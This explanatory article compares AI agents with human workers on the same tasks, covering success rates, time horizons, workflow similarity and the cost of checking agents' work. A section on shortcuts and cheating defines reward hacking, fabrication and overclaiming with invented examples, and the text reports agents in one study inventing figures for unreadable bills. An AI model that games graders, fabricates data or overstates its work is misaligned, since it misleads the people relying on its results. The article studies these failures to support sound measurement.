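# How AI agents and people do the same tasks: speed, capability and cheating

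## What does it mean to compare an AI agent with a person on the same task?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a folder of files. The language model itself takes in text and produces text, so it can answer a question on its own but needs other software to open a spreadsheet. Agents now do many of the tasks that people do at computers, such as fixing software, analysing data and preparing documents. Researchers compare the two by giving agents and people the same instructions and files, then measuring how each performs. The results can look contradictory because an agent may be much faster and cheaper than a person but get fewer tasks right, and because the person may be a newcomer to the project or someone who has worked on it for years.

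### One task, step by step

In a hypothetical office task, a folder holds twelve monthly attendance sheets, and the instruction is to write a one-page report naming every employee who arrived late more than ten times in the year.

The scaffold (some sources say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a command to list the files in the folder, and the scaffold runs the command and sends back the file names. The model opens one sheet, finds the column with the arrival times, and writes a short program to count late arrivals in all twelve sheets. The program stops with an error because one sheet has its dates in a different format. The scaffold sends back the error message, and the model corrects the program and runs it again. It then writes the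 report, saves it and sends a command that ends the run. Real scaffolds can be about this simple. In the basic one that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the model produced one command at a time until it submitted an answer or used up its allowance.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. When OpenAI's 2024 model o1 struggled with the tools, Kwa and colleagues moved it to a scaffold in which the model proposed six commands at each step and rated each one twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the best rating.

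The full record of the actions is called a trajectory. People leave trajectories too, if software records their screens, clicks and keystrokes, but the raw records are hard to compare. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) collected 48 human and 64 agent trajectories on 16 work tasks. People averaged 981 actions and agents 34, partly because one human action might type a short phrase while one agent action writes a whole file. To make the trajectories comparable, Wang and colleagues summarised each one as a workflow, a sequence of steps that each have their own sub-goal, such as cleaning the data.

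The grader is whatever decides whether the work counts as done. It can be a person, another model, a scoring program or a set of automated tests. For the attendance report, a program could compare the names with a correct list. Wang and colleagues used programs with several checkpoints, so a worker who got halfway received partial credit. A task is checkable if its result can be judged right or wrong quickly, cheaply and automatically. An automatic grader can miss errors because it tests only what its designers thought to test.

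### Five things "better" can mean

The success rate is the share of attempts that the grader passes. Quality beyond the pass mark is everything that makes one passing result more useful than another. Elapsed time runs from the instruction to the finished work, and cost covers wages or model fees. Throughput is the amount of work that many people, or many copies of one agent, finish in a given period when working in parallel.

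Wang and colleagues' results show how these measures can diverge. They tested ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The table describes agents in 2025, and agents can now finish much longer tasks. Wang and colleagues did not measure throughput, so the throughput row shows only how agents and people generally compare.

| Quantity | People | Agents | Who leads |
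|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Higher | 32.5–49.5% lower | People |
| Quality beyond the pass mark | Two of three built a company web page that also suited phones and tablets | All built pages for laptops only | People |
| Elapsed time | Slower | 88.3% less time, on tasks both completed | Agents |
| Cost per task | $24.79 | $0.94 or $2.39 (OpenHands, by model) | Agents |
| Throughput | One task at a time per person | Many copies at once | Agents |

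Each of these measures needs some care. A run that fails early looks fast, so the time in the table covers only tasks that both the agent and the person completed. This made little difference here, as the time saving over all tasks was 88.6%. When some attempts fail, a usable result costs more than an attempt. If an agent charges $2 an attempt and fails half the time, each success costs $4, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Scoring results only as pass or fail also loses information. Kwa and colleagues converted graded scores this way, using thresholds meant to represent human performance, so a result that just passed counted the same as an excellent one.

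Running many copies of an agent at once increases throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, but doesn't make each copy faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, needs about 1,000 runs to evaluate one agent. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these should in theory take about a day. But copies help only when the work can be divided among them. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because each repair exposes the next fault.

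### Which person, under which conditions?

A human baseline is the time, cost and success of people who do the same task as the agent under stated conditions. If those conditions change, the agent can look better or worse by comparison, even if its own performance stays the same.

The comparison depends first on who is hired. METR's contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Wang and colleagues hired three freelancers per task through Upwork, an online labour market, after looking at their portfolios and client ratings. Neither group represents people in general or the most skilled people. Top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, as one of the Kwa paper's main authors wrote in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026).

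Pay also affects how well people do, though perhaps less than expected. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people answered questions alone or with a chatbot, and their average accuracy on mathematics was higher in 19 of 27 comparisons when they were paid for correct answers. Bonuses can also distort behaviour. METR paid contractors extra for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that this gave them a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move to a task that promised better earnings.

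Human results also depend on which tools people can use. Kwa and colleagues drew on two main collections of longer tasks. In HCAST, a varied set of software tasks, contractors could not use certain AI tools. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each, people could use AI, which may have raised their scores. Wang and colleagues let their freelancers use any tools, and 24.5% of the human workflows involved AI. A baseline set by people using AI becomes outdated as the tools improve. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

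Familiarity with the code has the largest effect in this evidence. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on a handful of real repairs from one of METR's own code projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and both got full marks. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is tiny, but the gap is wide enough that an agent could comfortably beat a new hire and still lose to a colleague who knows the code.

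Finally, researchers have to decide how to treat people's failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues set task times using only the 286 successes among roughly 460 HCAST attempts. They reasoned that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom, interruption or missing expertise. But dropping failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to be left out.

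Published comparisons often leave all this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks (standard test sets) that combine images and language. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time and resources they had, and their incentives. It is reasonable to look for the same details in any claim that AI has passed "human level".

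### Time horizon

Time horizon combines the human baseline and the agent's success rate into one number. It is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

METR times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that very slow attempts pull up less. It runs the agent several times on every task and marks each run as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve in which the probability of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of human time:

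p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time people take, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer (METR, 2026). When t equals h, p is one half for any β.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a task that takes people two hours, the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. On a 30-minute task, t / h is a quarter and the chance is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. On an eight-hour task, t / h is 4 and the chance is 20%. So the agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. That gap is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the models they tested up to 2025.

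The two hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person. The most common misreading is that the agent works for two hours, but the calculation doesn't use the agent's running time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A task below the horizon may still not be worth handing over, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, as METR points out. The horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested, mostly self-contained software work by people with little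 prior context.

The time horizon curve is based on limited human data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that typically about four people attempt each of METR's 228 tasks, and that 29% of the tasks lack usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47% but barely changes how fast they double. The same calculation gave the human contractors a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low, for the reasons about pay and giving up described earlier.

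METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Shortcuts, cheating and honest mistakes

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that a pass means the person or agent did the work. This assumption is somewhat less safe for agents because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever behaviour earned a high score. Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose results can be checked, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes programming and mathematics as natural targets. If a grader passes behaviour its designers didn't want, training can reinforce that behaviour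 too.

Several different things can go wrong, and it helps to keep them apart. The examples below are invented and all use the attendance report.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Any route to a finished-looking result that skips work the task called for | The agent copies totals from a yearly summary instead of counting from the sheets |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader or the task set-up | Someone left the grader's list of correct names in the folder, and the agent copies it |
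| Cheating | A shortcut that was forbidden, or that the agent had good reason to know was unwanted | The instruction rules out the yearly summary, and the agent uses it anyway |
| Fabrication | Inventing data, results or evidence and presenting them as real | One sheet is an unreadable scan, and the agent makes up the arrival times |
| Overclaiming | Reporting more success than the work achieved | The agent checks two sheets and reports that it checked all twelve |
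| Honest error | A mistake in a real attempt, with nothing invented or hidden | The agent reads 3 April as 4 March and miscounts |

The categories overlap. Copying the list of correct names is reward hacking, and it is also cheating if the agent had good reason to know that nobody wanted it. Copying the yearly summary may be sensible or forbidden depending on one line in the instruction, so a trajectory without its instruction may not show which it was. Fabrication and honest error can produce the same wrong figure in the same cell. Wang and colleagues still distinguished them, and treated miscalculation as less worrying than the figures some agents invented for bills they could not read.

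Researchers use these words loosely. Kwa and colleagues use "cheating" both to explain why they recorded contractors' screens and to describe models' indirect use of banned programming functions. METR checks its runs for "reward hacks". When an agent that cannot read the user's files fetches other files from the web instead, Wang and colleagues classify this as tool misuse. By the definitions above, it is a shortcut and may be cheating. Two published rates with the same name can therefore count different behavior. The choice of definition also affects capability figures, because METR's reviewers can re-score a run they judge to be a reward hack, and each pass they overturn lowers the agent's success rate.

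## Do agents and people follow the same steps?

Agents and people usually go through the same stages of a task in the same order, but they often do quite different things within each stage. The most detailed evidence comes from the study by Wang and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose results on success and speed appeared earlier. Its main aim was to compare how people and agents work.

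### Tasks and workers

The researchers picked 287 occupations that involve computer work from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They sorted what people do in those jobs into skills and kept five: data analysis, engineering, computation (mostly administrative work such as matching invoices), writing and design. They estimate that these skills are relevant to 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents working alone.

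They then chose 16 tasks, four each for data analysis, engineering and computation and two each for writing and design. Most came from TheAgentCompany, an existing set of tests that simulates a software company. Three freelancers did each task, and so did all four agents. OpenHands counts as two of the four because it was run with two models.

### From keystrokes to workflows

A recording tool on the freelancers' computers logged every click and keystroke and took a screenshot each time. The average recording held 5,831 actions, because each letter typed counted separately. Merging runs of keystrokes and scrolls reduced this to the 981 given earlier. The researchers had complete logs for OpenHands. ChatGPT Agent and Manus show users only a commentary and pictures of the screen, so the researchers had to infer the actions from those.

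Software first split each recording by comparing consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and marking a boundary wherever the picture changed sharply, as when someone moves from a web browser to a code editor. This produced too many boundaries, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together. For example, it combined widening a column, putting the header in bold and adding borders in Excel into one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model also wrote a sub-goal for each step and grouped small steps into larger ones, up to the whole task, so the same recording could be examined in more or less detail.

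Finally, the model paired the steps in one workflow with those in another, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. One agent step can pair with two human steps. The match rate is the share of all steps, counting both workflows, that have a partner. Suppose a person's workflow has six steps and an agent's has four. If five of the person's steps and all four of the agent's have partners, the match rate is nine out of ten, or 90%. A second measure, order preservation, is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both workflows.

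Wang and colleagues again used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, to check whether the actions in each step fitted its written sub-goal and whether the step was distinct from those next to it. The actions fitted the sub-goal in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, and 83.8% of human steps and 98.1% of agent steps were distinct. The researchers also judged steps themselves, and their agreement with the model was 0.64 for the first test and 0.78 for the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

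That is reasonable support for the labels, though the first test was lenient because the model was told to accept a step if the actions at least attempted to move towards the goal. The pairing has less support. The researchers give no agreement figure for it, and the same model merged, labelled, judged and paired the steps, so the way it described them could make two workflows look more alike than they were. They also found that an agent's labels often just restated the instruction. One step was labelled as extracting data from receipts, but the agent had made the data up. A matched step therefore shows that the agent set out to do the same thing as the person, but not always that it succeeded.

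### The same outline

Overall, human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps were in the same order. The 83.0% equals the average of the rates for the five skills, which range from 90.0% for engineering to 72.1% for design. Because there were so few design tasks, the design rate was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% that the researchers treated as chance.

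A match rate between agents and people means little unless we know how often two people match each other. The paper's appendix gives that rate, along with a lower overall rate for agents and people.

| Workflows compared | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| An agent and a person, all pairs | 74.6% |
| An agent that reached the end and a person working without AI | 84.4% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |

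Across all pairs, agents' workflows resembled people's somewhat less than people's resembled each other's. Much of the gap came from agents that got stuck partway. Agents that finished matched people about as well as people matched each other, but that is partly because any worker who finishes has to go through the stages the task requires. The 99.8% figure for order is even weaker evidence, because the task fixes much of the order. For example, a worker has to analyse the data before putting the results on a slide.

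People who handed their whole task to an AI tool worked less like other people than the agents did. Their workflows were only a 40.3% match with those of people working without AI, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the tool's output. For people who used AI for a single step, the match was 76.8%. Based on the study's percentages, only about three freelancers handed over the whole task, so the 40.3% is a rough indication at best.

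### Making a slide deck

Agents and people follow broadly similar steps, but their methods differ greatly. Agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, which would be 60 of the 64 runs. In the data and administrative tasks where OpenHands wrote none, it had got stuck in the file-sharing site before reaching the main work. Agents wrote programs even for design. For a company web page, OpenHands drew a picture with a Python graphics library when it ran on GPT-4o, and wrote HTML, the code behind web pages, when it ran on Claude.

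One of the data-analysis tasks shows how differently agents and people can work while following the same broad steps. The worker has to clean and analyse stock data, draw charts, and then prepare slides and a script for a talk. The sketch below combines tools and habits that Wang and colleagues describe, rather than following any single recording.

A person tidies the data in Excel or in a Jupyter notebook, a document that shows code and its results together. The table stays on the screen, so a mistake is likely to show soon after it happens. The person makes a chart, adjusts it, and moves to PowerPoint or to Gamma, a slide tool with AI features. Partway through, they reread the instructions to see what the slides should contain. Then they arrange the slides by eye and change fonts and colours until the result looks professional.

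An agent begins by installing any software packages it needs. It then writes a Python program that loads the data, cleans it, calculates the results and saves the charts as image files. It writes another program to put the charts and text into a slide file. The agent checks that the file exists and may read back its contents, but it can finish the task without looking at a slide.

Both workflows include cleaning, analysis and slide-making, so they match at the top level. Within those steps, the person adjusts column widths and changes fonts, actions with no counterpart in the agent's code. This explains why the match rate falls so far within matched steps. There, agents matched people using programs at 34.9% and people using other tools at 7.1%.

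The gap between those two figures appeared for all four agents, but its size varied. OpenHands with GPT-4o had a 60.0% match with people who used programs, while the other three agents had 20.0% to 30.0%. Without OpenHands with GPT-4o, the average would fall from 34.9% to about 27%. The tasks may also explain some of the gap, since people who program probably do so mostly in data analysis and engineering, where agents and people were more alike. Even with the average at 34.9%, agents and people who both wrote code still differed in most of their detailed steps.

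### What people added

People reread the instructions while they worked, especially on long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that people do this because they cannot remember every detail, and that it also helps them clarify ambiguous instructions just before they need them. An agent usually still has the instructions in its context, so memory is less of a problem, but it can misread an ambiguous line as easily as a person can. In data analysis, agents made calculation errors in 37.5% of cases, which the researchers attribute to false assumptions about the instructions. For example, an agent might group entries by date without being asked.

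The more proficient freelancers also checked their work at intermediate points, sometimes by opening an image to see if it looked right. They did this more often when a program had produced the result, because people working directly on the screen can see their work as they go. Agents checked too, but often only that a file existed or had the right contents, which can't reveal an ugly chart or text that runs off a slide.

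People added some things the instructions didn't ask for. They used colour and layout to make spreadsheets and documents easier to read, and often supplied several versions of a logo or website. Only people made the company web page work on phones and tablets, which the researchers think reflects experience of what employers expect. An agent that leaves these things out has still followed its instructions, but a client might well prefer the person's version.

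At least one difference in method was easy to change. An agent had failed to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. When the researchers gave it a person's workflow, it looked at the bills one at a time, as the person had, and got the task right. The same kind of help did not work for an agent that could not navigate a file-sharing site, probably because it already knew what to do but could not do it.

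### How far the results reach

Three freelancers per task is a small sample, and the skill averages for writing and design each rest on two tasks. Each agent has only one trajectory per task, so the study cannot show how much an agent's method varies between attempts. The freelancers also worked on one set task at a time, whereas people ordinarily move between tasks when they use a computer. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) describes a way to separate the tasks in recordings that mix several of them.

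The biggest uncertainty is why the agents wrote so many programs. Their developers' choices partly explain it, since OpenHands is built mainly for coding and several agents had special tools for jobs such as generating images. But ChatGPT Agent and Manus still wrote programs even though they could also click and type on a screen. In one design task, ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, a visual design tool, spent many steps working out how to use it, and went back to writing code. People sometimes made the opposite switch, as when one freelancer tried to read the bills with text-recognition software, disliked the results and stopped using it.

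If agents wrote code mainly because they were bad at using screens, they should write less of it as their screen skills improve. These agents were from 2025, and one used a 2024 model. Later models are much better at using screens. According to Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the software for making workflows is public, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with newer agents. The 2026 studies so far use different tasks and measures of similarity, so their percentages are not comparable with the 83.0%.

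### What newer agents do with a screen

In *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six experienced programmers and an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro did the same 84 tasks in text-based applications such as file managers. Both could only read the screen and press keys. The agent had no programming tools and no access to files or source code.

Under these conditions the agent's route looked much like a person's. The order in which the agent used different kinds of keys was 60% similar to a person's, while two people were 63% similar to each other. The gaps on three other measures were also small, and some were in the agent's favour. Repeated runs of the agent were 74% to 86% similar to each other, so the agent varied less than a group of people. The similarity between the agent's route and a person's suggests that an agent's tools account for much of the difference in method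 that Wang and colleagues saw.

In the same experiment, the agent and people also used the keyboard differently. Letters and symbols made up 73.6% of the agent's key presses and 42.6% of people's. People used more of their key presses to move around the screen (42.4%, against 14.2% for the agent) and to delete (8.2% against 0.9%). It seems that the agent typed its input directly, while people moved to what they needed and corrected mistakes along the way.

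Agents also favor text on an ordinary desktop. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) recorded people and agents doing 60 everyday Windows tasks. The main agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked from screenshots and could use both mouse and keyboard. It typed out long web addresses that sighted people would usually copy and paste, and it never used keyboard shortcuts or dragged a file. It often completed tasks by typing commands at the command prompt instead of opening the folder that held the file. Because it worked through the screen, the agent also lost its usual speed advantage, taking more than three times as long per task as the eight sighted people.

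Some of the same researchers then compared 30 of these tasks at several levels of detail in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They scored how often the same actions, and short runs of actions, recurred in two trajectories. For clicks and key presses, the similarity score was 43 out of 100 between the agent and sighted people, and 86 among sighted people. For methods such as "open" or "edit", the scores were 74 and 77.

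This matches the pattern in the 2025 study, and the new method addresses one of the earlier weaknesses. A model chose the method labels from a fixed list of 14 without being given the task description, so it was less likely to find the same plan in both trajectories when it wasn't there. Its labels matched a person's for 79.5% of actions on average. But the list is coarse, so two people who are both "editing" may be doing very different things.

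In web browsing, text entry and mouse movements are enough to tell agents from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. All the agents completed the tasks, but some pasted whole passages at once, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A program trained on such habits could distinguish the agents from the students and from each other.

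### Side tasks and unfinished parts

In the desktop recordings, agents usually ended with the same main goal as people, but more often left out side goals such as looking for help or closing spare windows. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues counted 86 different goals among the sighted people and 45 for the agent. These counts exaggerate the difference, since eight people will produce more variety than one agent.

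The agent in these recordings verified its work more often than sighted people did. Yet a common failure in the same recordings was to complete every step except the last, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply", so the agent's checks evidently did not always catch the omission.

Agents can also leave out whole parts of a task. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), human judges reviewed desktop agents' trajectories on 305 tasks, most with several objectives. The agents completed 65.3% of the subgoals and never attempted 23.1%, which is about two thirds of those left unfinished. In some of these cases, the agent may already have been stuck on an earlier part of the task.

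### Command-line work and security testing

Agents take different steps from people even at the command line, which should suit them best. *TerminalWorld* (2026) turned recordings that developers had posted online into tasks, and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 200 of them. When an agent solved a task, a median of 21.4% of the distinct commands found in either its solution or the one based on the recording appeared in both. In one task, the recorded solution used a specialist tool to recover login details from captured network traffic, while agents used another tool together with Python.

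The 21.4% is hard to interpret without a comparison between two developers, since they might also choose different commands. The failed runs are more informative. In 55.3% of them, the agent never used a specialist tool that appeared in the recorded solution. One agent spent 56 rounds writing code to build a document file byte by byte, although programs for making that type of file were already installed.

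*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents had an advantage in listing possible targets systematically and attacking several at once, but they struggled with graphical interfaces. The strongest agent had a scaffold that could start extra agents to work in parallel. Step-by-step matching would miss this parallel work, because Wang and colleagues treat a workflow as a single sequence of steps.

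## How much faster and cheaper are agents once their work has been checked?

An agent usually finishes an attempt much faster and more cheaply than a person would. But someone then has to check the result, and repair or redo it if it is wrong. When researchers count that work too, the advantage shrinks a great deal, and on some tasks it disappears.

### Raw speed and price

The agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 took 88.3% less time than the freelancers on tasks that both completed, so they were about eight and a half times as fast. The paper's introduction gives a range of 88.3% to 96.6%, but 96.6% is the reduction in the number of actions, not in time.

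OpenHands cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, while the freelancers cost $24.79. These prices don't account for failures or for the time someone spends reading the result. The freelancers scored 84.6% on average, and the four agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%. The paper gives the agents' success rates as 32.5–49.5% lower, which fits these scores only if those figures are percentage points. In relative terms, the agents scored 37% to 59% lower.

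The gap between agents and freelancers depended heavily on the kind of work. In writing, OpenHands with Claude scored 91.7%, close to the freelancers' 94.4%. In engineering, the agents averaged 25.0% and the freelancers 91.7%, partly because the agents often had trouble setting up software and starting servers.

Agents are much slower when they have to work through a screen. The Windows agent, for example, took more than three times as long as people. Newer models are quicker but still far from instant. In OpenAI's simulated timings on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes a task and scored 72.6%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

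Unfinished work can also distort a comparison. Clark's *Import AI 466* describes a test in which people working with an AI model in August 2025 took 181 minutes to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, took under ten minutes. The times differ by a factor of about 19, but the model didn't finish one task that people had also found difficult.

### Rebuilding a whole program

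The most striking figures from 2026 come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and look at some example tests. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

The agent can score its code against the visible tests while it works. An average of 34% of the tests are hidden from it, so it can't pass by storing a list of correct answers. As Epoch AI explains, the agent also has no internet access, and the original program is absent during scoring, which blocks other ways of cheating.

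One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so technically they did not solve the task.

Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, which makes the agent 6 to 49 times as fast. Even at the low end, 80 hours of an engineer's time at $50 an hour would cost $4,000, about 16 times what the agent cost.

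Gotree is a success picked from a mixed set of results. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and 8 of the 25 programs in the original tests were not fully solved by any model. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The programs are open source, so the models may also have seen the original code during training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs that showed no signs of it and failed on others that did. It concluded that memorisation did not dominate the results but could not rule out some effect.

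MirrorCode differs most from ordinary work in that the original program provides both a complete specification and an automatic check. Once the tests exist, checking another attempt costs almost nothing. By contrast, a client who orders a report or a website has no finished copy to compare it with.

### When delegation pays

A simple calculation shows how much checking a client can afford. Suppose an agent tries the task first, someone checks the result, and a person redoes the whole task if the agent has failed. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of running the agent, c the cost of checking, and p the probability that the agent succeeds. The client pays for the agent and the check every time, but pays for the person only when the agent fails. The average cost is therefore:

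a + c + (1 − p) × h

Delegation pays if this is less than h, the cost of giving the task straight to a person. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

c < p × h − a

The right-hand side is the most that checking can cost before delegation loses money. With the freelancers' price of $24.79, a cost of $2.39 for OpenHands with Claude, and an illustrative success rate of 50%, the limit is 0.5 × $24.79 − $2.39, or about $10. If the checker charges the freelancer's hourly rate, the check has to take less than about 40% of the time the task itself would take.

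| Agent's success rate | Most that checking can cost | As a share of the person's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | Under 1% |
| 25% | $3.80 | 15% |
| 50% | $10.00 | 40% |
| 75% | $16.20 | 65% |
| 95% | $21.20 | 85% |

When agents are this cheap, their success rate matters much more than their price. OpenHands cost $1.45 less per task with GPT-4o than with Claude, but its average score was lower, at 34.5% against 50.3%. If those scores were success probabilities, the client could spend up to about $7.60 on checking the GPT-4o agent's work and $10.10 on checking the Claude agent's. Both limits are probably too high, because the scores include partial credit and the share of tasks that an agent got entirely right may be lower.

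The rule gives a tighter cost limit for harder projects. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance work such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent, running Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, or $600 each on average. Multiplying $600 by 15.8% gives about $95, which is the most that running the agent and checking its work can cost per project.

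That figure assumes the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. If it succeeds mostly on cheap ones, the limit is lower. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit an agent can do much better by delegating only those.

### Errors that the check misses

The basic rule assumes that the checker catches every error. Suppose instead that a share m of the agent's wrong results gets past the check, and that each one eventually causes a loss of L. The rule becomes:

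c < p × h − a − (1 − p) × m × (L − h)

The last part is the average extra cost of missed errors. It uses L − h because a missed error causes a loss (L) but saves the client from paying someone to redo the task (h).

In the earlier example with a 50% success rate, suppose the checker misses one wrong result in ten. If each missed error costs $100, the limit on checking falls from $10 to about $6.20. At $225, about nine times the price of the task, delegation can't save money even if checking is free. A mistake in a payroll or a tax return could easily cost more than that. A more careful check would miss fewer errors but take longer.

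In Wang and colleagues' study, agents made some errors that would be easy to miss, such as inventing plausible figures for unreadable bills. The researchers also found that calculation errors in data analysis were hard to detect.

People make mistakes too, but the rule counts their work as correct. If nobody checks the freelancers' work, a fair comparison should add the cost of their errors to h. That would raise the amount worth spending on the agent and the check.

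### How long checking takes

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study that compares AI with industry experts on real work tasks, models the same process. An expert asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the task from scratch if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model. With one draft, the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is acceptable, they finish 1.39 times as fast.

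These figures are low mainly because, in the model, the expert redoes a failed task from scratch. Reviewing a draft also takes about 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task, an estimate based on how long graders spent on each piece of work. Under the break-even rule, at least 28% of an agent's drafts have to be acceptable before delegation saves any time. The 1.12 figure implies that about 39% of GPT-5's drafts were acceptable.

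Review time also limits how much a better model can help. Even if every draft were acceptable, an expert who reviewed them all would be only 3.56 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. If the drafts also appeared instantly, the expert would be about 3.7 times as fast. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it reported a speed advantage of about 100 times, but that counted only the model's time.

Experts can sometimes fix a failed draft instead of starting again, so the true figure for GPT-5 probably lies between 1.12 and 3.56. In METR (2025), researchers reviewed 15 code changes written by an AI agent and found that none was ready to add to the project. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one. Changes that had passed the project's automated tests would still need 26 minutes on average, and never less than 15.

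That agent's success rate was zero by a strict pass-or-fail standard, but using it could still have saved time. If a person repairs the result instead of starting again, delegation is worthwhile when running the agent, checking its work and repairing it cost less in total than doing the task by hand. A 42-minute repair may be justified on a job that would otherwise take three hours, but not on one that would take half an hour.

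Newer models make fewer errors, but their work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### People working with AI

The calculations so far assume that the agent works alone and a person checks afterwards, but people often use AI while they work. Among the freelancers Wang and colleagues studied, those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct what the AI produced.

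These results rest on about nine workflows in the first group and three in the second. The less skilled freelancers were also more likely to hand over the whole task, so they might have been slower anyway. Still, when the researchers divided up data-analysis work that Manus had failed, with a person finding the necessary files and the agent doing the rest, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet. The analysis took 68.7% less time than it took a person working alone.

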